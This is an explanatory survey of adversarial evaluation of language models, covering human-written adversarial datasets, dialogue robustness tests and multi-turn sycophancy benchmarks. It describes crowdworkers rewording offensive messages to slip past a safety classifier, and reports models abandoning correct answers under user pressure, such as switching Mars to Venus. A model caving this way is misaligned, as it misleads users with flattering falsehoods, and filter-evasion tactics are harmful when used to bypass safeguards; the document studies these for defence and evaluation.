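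Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, tried to repair models without retraining them. They studied irrelevant text that no one had optimised. For example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's raw score for "Berlin". In five open models of at most 8 billion parameters, they traced part of the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These heads attended partly to the irrelevant text and drew less support for the right answer from the question. Preventing about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, and the models could still largely benefit from added text that contained the answer.

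## Examples written by people to defeat a model

Programs that search for inputs that make a model fail often produce strange text. People can look for a model's weaknesses using ordinary sentences, and seeing the model's answer to each attempt helps them decide what to try next. From 2019 on, several research groups used this method, called human-and-model-in-the-loop data collection, to build large datasets in rounds.

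1. **Write.** A person writes an item, such as a question about a passage, and gives the correct answer.
2. **Answer.** The model answers at once. If it is right, the writer can try again.
3. **Check.** Other people answer the items that fooled the model. An item counts only if they confirm the writer's answer, because the writer may have been the one who was wrong.
4. **Retrain.** The researchers train a new model on the collected items, and the writers in the next round face that model.

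In effect, people carry out the search in a black-box attack, and the results can serve as a test set or as training data.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the method to build a dataset usually called ANLI. A writer received a short passage as the premise and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. Writers had up to five tries per premise in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each success, with a third to break ties, and writers earned a bonus for those that were confirmed.

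One premise from the third round is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field, where the crowd chanted its name. The writer had to produce an entailment and wrote "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." The model answered "neutral", but both checkers agreed with the writer. Writers also had to suggest why the model had failed. This one explained that people who chant a name must believe they know it, and guessed that the word "believe" had made the statement seem uncertain and led the model to label it neutral.

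| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to defeat | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | As before, plus round 2 |
| Premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
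| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers converted to NLI. In the last two rounds, each turn used one of several RoBERTa models, chosen at random, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

The writers' success rate fell by more than half after the first round. It rose slightly in the third round because of the new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia premises it fell further, to 6.9%. About half of the apparent model errors in the last two rounds failed the check, compared with 38% in the first. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent errors may be mistakes by the writers.

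The test sets contain only confirmed errors. The table gives percentage accuracy on each one and on the matched half of MNLI.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | Plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | Plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
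| RoBERTa | Plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| XLNet | All of the above | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |

BERT's score of zero in round 1 does not measure its quality, because that test set consists of examples BERT got wrong. Selecting examples that a model got wrong also exaggerates the benefit of retraining it. RoBERTa gained about 25 points on round 2 after training on that round's data, and about as much on round 3. BERT, which nobody was trying to fool in those rounds, gained about 13 points each time. That is still a substantial improvement, and retraining did not lower RoBERTa's score on MNLI.

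### What the ANLI writers exploited

More than 30% of the items in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI required reasoning about numbers, often dates and ages. More than half the items in every round required outside knowledge, such as the fact that Rwanda has no coast. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later labelled all three development sets by type of inference in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, so that researchers can compare models on each type.

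Training on ANLI helped most with the kinds of problems its writers had targeted most. On the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. It made almost no difference on items with added tautologies, perhaps because few writers would think to add "and true is true".

People writing examples to fool a model cannot rely on clues that the model has already learned to use. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI did no better than chance on ANLI. But the writers left new clues in their hypotheses, and a RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on the hypotheses of all the datasets, including ANLI, scored above chance, with 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. Including the premises added less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test items are too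 hard for the model to make use of the premise.

Some of the clues seem to be habits of individual writers. Part of the test set comes from people who wrote none of the training data. Before training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored about the same on this part as on the whole test set (31.4% and 31.1%). After training, it scored 4 points lower on this part than on the whole. Nie and colleagues consider the difference negligible.

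### Three models in "Beat the AI"

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) varied only the strength of the model that crowdworkers tried to defeat. The workers wrote questions about SQuAD paragraphs and marked the correct answers in the text. A worker won if the model's answer had an F1 score of 40% or less against the worker's own. The researchers used three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, all trained on SQuAD, and collected 12,000 questions with each. The three sets together make up AdversarialQA.

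| Model to defeat | Its F1 on SQuAD | Writers' success rate | Questions others could answer | Human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 83% | 73.7 |

A question passed the check if at least one of three other people gave a matching answer. The human F1 scores cover only questions that passed, so questions that defeat stronger models are harder for people too.

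The researchers classified 100 questions from each set. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Writers facing stronger models used more outside knowledge and asked more questions that combine several facts. The writers also asked for fewer dates, names and numbers than SQuAD's writers had, probably because models are good at finding a phrase of the right type.

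Some differences between the question sets reflect weaknesses specific to one model. Comparisons made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF, but 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa.

Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions from a single set to see whether this helped with the others. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
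|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

RoBERTa improved on questions written against it almost as much when trained on questions that had defeated BiDAF, a far weaker model, as when trained on questions written against RoBERTa itself. A dataset can therefore remain useful for training after the model used to collect it is obsolete. Training only on questions written against stronger models lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD questions, but adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set avoided this drop.

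BiDAF could not learn from any of the three sets. After training on the questions written to defeat it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on that set and 20.9 on SQuAD, compared with 15.7 and 54.3 after training on SQuAD. The same kind of model had learned to resist AddSent, whose distractors follow a fixed pattern.

Part of the difficulty comes from chance. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data with new random seeds, BERT's F1 on the questions written against it rose from 5.3 to 29.4, and the two other models improved by 16 and 21 points. Many of the questions had apparently exploited quirks of a single training run.

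The best remedy was to generate more questions. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a program wrote a much larger set of questions based on the human-written ones. Crowdworkers fooled a model trained with the generated questions 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a model trained without them. This is stronger evidence than a score on a fixed test set, because the crowdworkers could adapt to the new model.

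### Offensive messages in a conversation

People who want to send offensive messages can also adapt by rewording them until a filter lets them through. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers imitate this in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, starting with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers wrote messages that they considered unacceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online" but the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

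Over three rounds of 1,000 messages each, the average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then to 1.60. Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without a model to defeat, and 18.2% of these contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of messages in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The adversarial messages more often used negation or figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word.

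The table gives F1 on the offensive class for the original classifier and for two versions that had further training.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Messages written without a model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus messages written without a model | 82.1 | 88.0 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Plus three adversarial rounds | 78.0 | 83.7 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

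More offensive messages alone did little against the later attacks. The adversarial messages helped much more, but they lowered the score on the Wikipedia comments by about 5 points.

These classifiers judged each message alone, and some messages are offensive only as replies. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply that the best classifier would miss. The average score rose again, to 2.89 points, and the messages became shorter because the conversation supplied part of the meaning. In one example, one speaker mentions working at a gas station, and the other replies "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station".

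The researchers then trained classifiers on these replies with and without the preceding conversation. Including the conversation helped most when the model could tell it apart from the reply. A BERT model that marks the two as separate segments scored 66.4 with the conversation and 59.0 without it. Without the segment marking, the gain was only 3.7 points. A simpler classifier, which averages the vectors of all the words, fell from 37.1 to 23.6 when it also received the conversation.

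### The case for moving targets

Several of these researchers later argued in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) that the whole field should test its models this way, because benchmarks were quickly becoming outdated. Models had reached the top of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, within a year, yet still failed simple challenge sets. A benchmark that starts a new round whenever models catch up cannot become outdated in the same way. Researchers can also measure progress by the share of attempts in which people fool the model.

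The Dynabench platform put models online for anyone to attack, starting with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. The confirmed error rates ranged from 33% for NLI to 44% for hate speech, which Kiela and colleagues took as proof that none of the tasks was close to solved. These rates depend on how researchers count. Nearly all of the NLI examples came from ANLI, for which Nie and colleagues had reported a confirmed error rate of 9.5%. Researchers can use the rates to compare models only if they all use the same interface and count attempts in the same way.

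A changing benchmark makes it hard to compare new results with old ones. Kiela and colleagues answer that translation researchers already manage with a new test set every year, and they recommend testing models on all past rounds as well as the latest. *Dynaboard*, by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), made this easier by running submitted models on the platform, and *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform to new tasks. Examples also cost more to write and check for ANLI, at about $1 each, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. The extra cost could still be worthwhile if the dataset stays useful for longer.

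### Whether such test sets measure one model's quirks

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that the standard benchmarks were failing but reject collecting examples that defeat current models as the remedy. They argue that such examples are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. On a test set made up of questions the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better. Researchers could therefore get the top score with a model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer. The test set also excludes questions the first model can already answer. If that model handles negation well, few questions about negation will remain, and a later model that handles negation badly will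 lose few points for it.

In the ANLI results, the ranking of BERT and RoBERTa changed with the model that the examples were written to defeat. When both were trained on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by 4 points on MNLI. It led by 48 points on the round written to defeat BERT, but trailed by 3 to 7 points on the rounds written to defeat RoBERTa. Both models scored below chance on those later rounds, so their order there is weak evidence of which is better at inference.

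Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the objection more broadly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Most of their experiments used an automatic filter, AFLite, instead of human writers. AFLite trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and deletes the items that these classifiers usually get right. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and stronger adversaries produced test sets that were harder for nearly every model. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set.

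The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and a model did especially badly on a set that its own pretrained version had filtered. The filter also kept an unusually large share of items on which human annotators had disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most doubtful labels. ANLI and AdversarialQA were also harder for all models, and hardest for the models that people had written the examples to fool, but Phang and colleagues caution that two datasets are too few for a firm conclusion.

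Kiela and colleagues propose using several models with different architectures at once. The fourth round of NLI on Dynabench used two, and an item that fools both is less likely to depend on a quirk of either. They admit that this cannot guarantee a fair test of future models. XLNet's results offer some evidence that items written to fool RoBERTa are also hard for other models. XLNet was never in the loop, but it still got only about half of the last two ANLI rounds right after training on all the data.

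Bowman and Dahl see a use for contests that measure how hard it is for people to fool each of several systems. Because people write examples against every system, none has the advantage of having been left out when the examples were written. They would hold these contests occasionally and use ordinary benchmarks, with better labels and enough examples, for everyday comparisons.

### Whether the data help on other tests

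*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that measured the value of adversarial questions as training data. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus for fooling a model.

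The researchers then built training sets with equal numbers of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample of all the questions the same workers had written, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training separately on about 11,300 questions of each kind.

| Training questions | AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | SQuAD | NewsQA | BioASQ | DROP |
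|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 35.6 | 34.1 |
| All attempts to fool BERT | 21.3 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on AdversarialQA and DROP, whose writers also had to defeat a model, but usually worsened them on other datasets. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead, ordinary questions led to significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. Mixing the new questions with 23,100 existing ones narrowed the gap on some datasets but did not give adversarial questions a clear advantage.

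The sample of all attempts usually did better than the successful attempts alone, even on AdversarialQA. Selecting only the model's errors distorts the mix of questions. Among the questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. The model was probably good at finding dates, so writers learned not to ask for them.

This experiment had one round, and its writers faced models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that many rounds should correct the imbalance, because writers have to look for other kinds of items once the model improves on one kind. They collected 20 rounds of NLI hypotheses under three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model they retrained after every round. To allow fast progress, they used only ten premise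 paragraphs and collected 550 hypotheses per round in each condition. They tested on about 1,000 items that NLI researchers had written without a model in the loop.

After the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results, which fits what Kaushik and colleagues found. By round 20 the order had reversed, and training on data collected against the updated model led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. Data collected against the fixed model came in between. The adversarial hypotheses were also more varied and contained fewer annotation artefacts.

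This is good evidence that the number of rounds matters, but the training and test items were about the same ten paragraphs. The experiment therefore does not show that the advantage would carry over to new texts, where Kaushik and colleagues had found the losses. The two studies also concern different tasks. Mixing adversarial data with ordinary data is still the safest way to use it, and Nie, Bartolo, Kiela and their colleagues all recommend or practise this.

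### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ANLI has remained difficult for models longer than GLUE did. In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance on it when given a few examples in the prompt. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested LLMs that had not been trained on the ANLI task and found scores between 51% and 78%, compared with 56% for the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on it. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

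Grok 4.7, which had the highest score, did better on ANLI than on MNLI, so a dataset designed to be harder is not necessarily harder for a newer model. Bowman and Dahl's objection also applies here. People wrote the ANLI items to fool BERT and RoBERTa in 2019, not these LLMs, so a high score mainly shows that a model avoids those older models' mistakes. It does not measure how often a determined writer could fool the model today.

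Published AdversarialQA scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In 2020, the best F1 scores after training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets were 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, 65.1 on those written against BERT and 54.2 on those written against RoBERTa. Human scores on the three sets ranged from 73.7 to 78.5. Each question has only one accepted answer, so a strong LLM could lose points for a correct answer with slightly different wording. Its scores would be hard to interpret unless people also checked its answers.

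## Dialogue models and edited conversations

Dialogue models are harder to score than question answering models because many different replies to the same message can be good. In 2018, Niu and Bansal worked around this by comparing a model's scores before and after they edited the conversation. They checked whether the score stayed the same when the edit preserved the meaning and fell when the edit changed it.

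### Two tasks and seven edits

Niu and Bansal's first task uses a million two-person conversations from chat logs in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The model reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Activity F1 compares the technical verbs in the model's reply, such as "install", with those in the reply from the log, and entity F1 does the same for technical nouns, such as "root". They tested VHRED, a recurrent network that summarises each message and then the whole conversation, and Reranking-RL, a model trained with reinforcement learning to avoid dull replies that would fit any conversation.

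In the second task, CoCoA, two programs each hold a private list and must find the one entry that appears in both. On each turn, a program either writes a message or selects an entry, which its partner can see. A wrong guess does not end the game. The main score is the percentage of games in which the programs find the matching entry.

The table shows the edits for the Ubuntu task. The first five are Should-Not-Change edits and the last two are Should-Change edits.

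| Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | save your ubuntu files and reinstall Windows | your save ubuntu and files Windows reinstall |
| Dropped stopwords | Ben ate the carrot | Ben ate carrot |
| Word-by-word paraphrase | the display should be set properly | the displaying ought to be set correctly |
| Generated paraphrase | You may need to create one yourself | You may be required to create one |
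| Grammar errors | have decent hardware | have descent hardwares |
| Negation | I want some coffee | I don't want some coffee |
| Antonyms | You need to install Ubuntu | You need to uninstall Ubuntu |

Stopwords are very common words, such as "the", that carry little meaning. The word-by-word paraphrases come from a database of equivalent phrases, and the generated ones come from a neural network trained on five million paraphrase pairs. A program made the grammar errors, mostly by reversing corrections that editors had made to journal articles.

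Each cell in the next table gives VHRED's activity F1 and then its entity F1, out of 100. On unedited conversations, the ordinary model scored 5.94 and 3.52.

| Edit | Ordinary model, edited input | Retrained model, unedited input | Retrained model, edited input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 6.10, 3.42 | 6.42, 3.74 | 6.47, 3.64 |
| Dropped stopwords | 5.49, 3.44 | 6.29, 3.71 | 6.23, 3.82 |
| Word-by-word paraphrase | 5.38, 3.18 | 6.32, 3.87 | 6.39, 3.83 |
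| Generated paraphrase | 4.25, 2.48 | 6.11, 3.66 | 5.89, 3.60 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60, 3.09 | 6.05, 3.69 | 5.93, 3.67 |
| Negation | 6.06, 3.42 | 6.07, 3.46 | 5.01, 3.12 |
| Antonyms | 5.85, 3.56 | 5.98, 3.56 | 5.43, 3.43 |

Generated paraphrases lowered both scores the most, by more than a quarter. Some of that loss may be legitimate because some paraphrases changed the meaning of the original. The network turned "download latest compat-wireless and compile" into "download latest and compile", which no longer names the software, and "any idea on options to fix?" into "you don't know about options to fix?" Human raters gave the paraphrases an average of 3.26 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.54 for pairs from the network's training data.

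### Why an unchanged score is the failure

Negating the requests hardly changed VHRED's scores, which went from 5.94 and 3.52 to 6.06 and 3.42. Reranking-RL's scores also barely changed, going from 5.67 and 3.73 to 5.61 and 3.79. Unlike after a Should-Not-Change edit, the scores should have fallen here. The reference reply answers the original request, so a model that accounted for the negation should use fewer of the reference's technical terms and score lower.

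In one conversation, a user suggested reinstalling grub, the program that starts the computer's operating system. VHRED replied that it had a Windows XP partition and wanted to install Ubuntu on it. When the user instead suggested *not* reinstalling grub, VHRED gave the same reply.

The replies were not always identical, however. Niu and Bansal averaged the word vectors in each reply and measured the similarity between replies before and after an edit, with 1 meaning the same. For VHRED, the similarity was 0.69 after negation, 0.58 after word-by-word paraphrasing and 0.40 after generated paraphrasing. Rewording a message therefore changed the model's replies more than negating it did. This is partly because rewording alters more words, but a model that followed the meaning would show the opposite pattern.

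Some Should-Change edits don't call for a new reply. The program negates the first verb of each utterance, whatever that verb is, and its antonyms include "depends off" for "depends on", which is a mistake rather than a reversal. Niu and Bansal had people rate the generated paraphrases but report no such check for these edits. A perfect model would therefore keep some of its replies, though far from all of them.

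### Teaching a model to change its answer

For the Should-Not-Change edits, Niu and Bansal paired each edited conversation with the original reply and trained as usual. A negated request has no reply in the log, and training on the old one would teach the model to ignore the negation, so they used a loss that tells the model what not to say. Let s be an original conversation, a the version with its meaning changed, and t the reply to the original. The loss has two parts:

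L = L_ML + α · L_MM

L_ML = −Σ log P(tᵢ | sᵢ)

L_MM = Σ max(0, M + log P(tᵢ | aᵢ) − log P(tᵢ | sᵢ))

The first part, maximum likelihood, is the ordinary training loss. The second, the max-margin loss, compares the probability of the same reply after the original and edited conversations. It is zero if the reply's log-probability is higher after the original by at least the margin M. Niu and Bansal set M to 0.1, so the reply must be at least about 1.1 times as probable after the original for this loss to be zero. They weighted the two parts equally (α = 1).

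Suppose the reply has a probability of 0.0200 after the original request and 0.0198 after the negated one. The difference in log-probability is only 0.01, so the penalty is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, and training pushes the two probabilities apart. If the second falls to 0.0100 and the first stays at 0.0200, the difference is 0.69 and the penalty is zero.

This didn't work on an already trained model. It had learned to give the reply from the log after the original conversation, so the margin was already large enough and the penalty was zero from the start. Training from scratch for every edit would have taken too long. Niu and Bansal therefore replaced t in the max-margin loss with the reply the model currently preferred. That reply changed as the model learned, so training kept producing new cases to correct.

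After this training, VHRED's scores on negated requests fell from 6.06 and 3.42 to 5.01 and 3.12, and Reranking-RL's fell from 5.61 and 3.79 to 4.92 and 2.78. The models had become more sensitive to negation, as intended. But the max-margin loss only pushes a model away from its old reply and doesn't teach it a better one. In the conversation about grub, the retrained VHRED replied twice in one sentence that it didn't know how to do that.

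Training on the Should-Not-Change edits also improved the replies to unedited conversations. VHRED's scores rose to 6.74 and 3.97 when the training data combined all five kinds of edit. Extra training alone probably does not explain this. To check the max-margin method, Niu and Bansal trained further with the same combined loss but replaced the edited conversations with random ones. Performance did not change significantly.

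They also made VHRED resistant to one kind of edit, grammar errors, without adversarial training. They did this by splitting rare words into parts, such as "cakes" into "cake" and "s", so that a wrong ending leaves most of the word recognisable. With grammar errors in the input, this version scored 5.86 and 3.54, close to its 5.99 and 3.66 without them. It also needed only about a quarter of the vocabulary.

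### What such low scores can show

Two experts might give equally useful advice without sharing a technical term, but F1 measures only overlap with the advice in the log, so a score of 6 out of 100 does not mean that 94% of the replies were bad. An older network scored 1.18 and 0.87 on the same task, so VHRED had learned something. Still, its replies overlap little with the log, which makes small differences in score hard to interpret. For example, swapping words raised activity F1 from 5.94 to 6.10, a statistically significant gain, but this is not evidence that scrambling a message helps a model understand it.

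The result for negation is also weaker evidence than a clear drop would be, because a score this low might not reflect real changes in the replies. However, the retrained models' scores on negated requests did fall, by about a point of activity F1 for VHRED, so the measure can reflect a change in what a model says.

As a separate check on the improvement from 5.94 to 6.74, human raters compared 100 replies from each retrained VHRED with those of the ordinary version, one rater per pair. They preferred the version trained on all the Should-Not-Change edits 49 times and the ordinary one 28 times, and called the rest ties. Chance would produce a lead that large only about 2% of the time. Most of the other comparisons were too close to interpret. For example, the version trained on word-by-word paraphrases lost by 37 to 41 although its F1 had risen. The raters judged how natural and coherent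 the replies were, and most of them would not have known whether the technical advice was right.

### Two programs that did not need to talk

None of the edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models affected DynoNet, the best system for CoCoA. To find out why, Niu and Bansal made much cruder changes to the messages that two copies of DynoNet sent each other.

| Messages | Games completed | Average turns |
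|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94% | 16.1 |
| Every word random | 82% | 22.9 |
| Random words, but names of entities kept | 95% | 17.2 |
| Names replaced with misleading ones | 77% | 24.1 |

DynoNet performed just as well when the messages contained only random words and the names of entities, such as schools and companies. Niu and Bansal conclude that the programs ignored everything else in their partner's messages. Such a system could not account for negation, because it would ignore the word "no" that distinguishes having no friends at a company from having several.

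Even with completely random messages, the two programs found the shared entry in 82% of games by selecting entries until they matched. A high completion rate on this task is therefore poor evidence that the programs are conversing. Niu and Bansal did not try adversarial training here. A program cannot tell when a name it receives is misleading, so training would have taught it to ignore its partner's names altogether.

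### Shuffled and missing history

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, extended this kind of test to four conversation datasets and ten ways of damaging the conversation history. They trained the models on intact conversations and damaged the history only during testing.

They measured perplexity instead of comparing replies. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word that the model gives to the real next reply. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. If destroying some information barely raises the perplexity, the model made little use of that information. The table shows the increases on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, for two recurrent networks and a small transformer, the architecture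 behind today's LLMs.

| Change to the history | Recurrent | Recurrent with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 32.9 | 29.7 | 28.7 |
| Only the last message kept | +1.7 | +4.8 | +3.3 |
| Last message removed | +5.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Order of messages reversed | +4.0 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
| All nouns removed | +1.1 | +2.2 | +2.6 |
| Words shuffled within every message | +3.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |

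The transformer predicted the replies best but was almost insensitive to word order. On Persona Chat, a set of conversations between strangers, shuffling the words raised its perplexity by 0.01. It seems to have treated each message as an unordered collection of words, as some inference models do. The usual test would not have revealed this, since the model least sensitive to order also had the best score.

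A small increase in perplexity can hide a larger effect, though. Perplexity averages over all the words of a reply, including many that are easy to predict from the words just before them, so a much worse prediction of one important word may barely change it. A reply can also remain sensible when the history is scrambled. In one conversation about buying a silk coat, a recurrent model produced "How much is it?" both before and after shuffling. A person who could pick out "buy", "silk" and "coat" might well have said the same.

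The models did use history when the task required it. In a restaurant-booking dataset with very predictable replies, shuffling the order of the messages raised a recurrent model's perplexity from 1.3 to about 45. In a version of the shared-entry task, keeping only the last message raised the transformer's perplexity from 10.6 to about 31.

### Chatbots that give up correct answers

Current chatbots can follow a conversation far better than these models, which has exposed them to a different problem. When a user objects to a correct answer without giving a reason, the objection adds no information about the question, so a model that changes its answer is oversensitive. Researchers call this sycophancy when the model defers to what the user seems to believe. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a 2023 experiment found that models reversed 46% of their answers when asked "Are you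 sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, built a larger test called MT-Consistency. It has 700 multiple-choice questions, most of them on academic subjects. If a model answers correctly, the user objects in up to eight ways:

- asking whether the model is sure
- disagreeing and telling it to think again
- proposing a particular wrong answer
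- saying that they trusted the model and now feel misled
- calling the response stupid
- claiming to be an expert
- claiming that most people disagree
- pretending that the model had given the wrong answer and agreeing with it

In one version of the test, the user repeats a single objection for eight rounds. In the other, the user raises eight different objections in random order. Mixed objections lowered accuracy more, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 Max. The researchers report accuracy as a share of all the questions, so the figure depends on both a model's initial accuracy and how often it keeps its correct answers under pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 85% right at first and averaged 63% under pressure, so it kept about three quarters of its correct answers. GPT-4o fell from 78% to an average of 71%, so it kept about nine tenths.

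They also scored the timing of errors. The position-weighted consistency is Σ sᵢγⁱ, where sᵢ is 1 if the answer in round i is correct and 0 otherwise, and γ is below ½. Each round then counts for more than all later rounds together, so a model that errs immediately scores lower than one whose first error comes later.

### How long an answer survives

Members of the same group next studied when models first give way. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to 36,951 rounds of MT-Consistency conversations with nine models. The "death" is the first wrong answer, in round T. The hazard h(t) is the chance that it comes in round t if the model has been right until then, and the chance of surviving beyond round t is

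S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

With a constant hazard of 10%, for example, a correct answer would survive all eight rounds 43% of the time.

The researchers found that the hazard rose sharply when one user message differed greatly in content from the one before, but greater total change over the conversation appeared to lower it. They suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

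The second result may have a simpler explanation, because the total is a sum over rounds and can only become large in conversations that have already lasted many rounds. The researchers point out that two statistical methods agree, but both use the same running total. The first result is also hard to separate from the wording of the eight objections. All the user messages come from this list, so a large jump between messages may just reflect a particularly effective objection.

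The method was more convincing as a warning system. Of 140 test conversations, 88 ended in an error. The method raised an alarm before the error in 76% of those 88 and raised a false alarm in 19% of the other 52. For a simple threshold on the change between messages, the rates were 62% and 32%. The researchers ran this test on finished conversations, so they do not know whether acting on an alarm would have prevented the error.

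### Reasoning models under the same objections

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine models with the eight mixed objections. These models work through a problem before answering, which might help them defend their conclusions. For each model, the table counts only the questions it first got right. "Gave way" means that at least one later answer was wrong.

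| Model | Correct at first (of 700) | Gave way at least once | Average accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 (5%) | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 (6%) | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 (7%) | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 (13%) | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 (14%) | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 (16%) | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 (20%) | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 (40%) | 89.9% |
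| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 (52%) | 86.3% |

GPT-4o, the comparison model, averaged 91.3%. Seven of the nine other models scored higher and two scored lower. Claude 4.5 gave the most correct answers at first but also abandoned the most. In about half of those cases, it later returned to the correct answer and kept it. In one example, it correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when told that most people disagreed.

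The paper also suggests that some models corrected their own errors under questioning, because their average accuracy is higher in the later rounds than at the start. This inference is mistaken because the initial figure covers all 700 questions, while the later one covers only those the model first got right.

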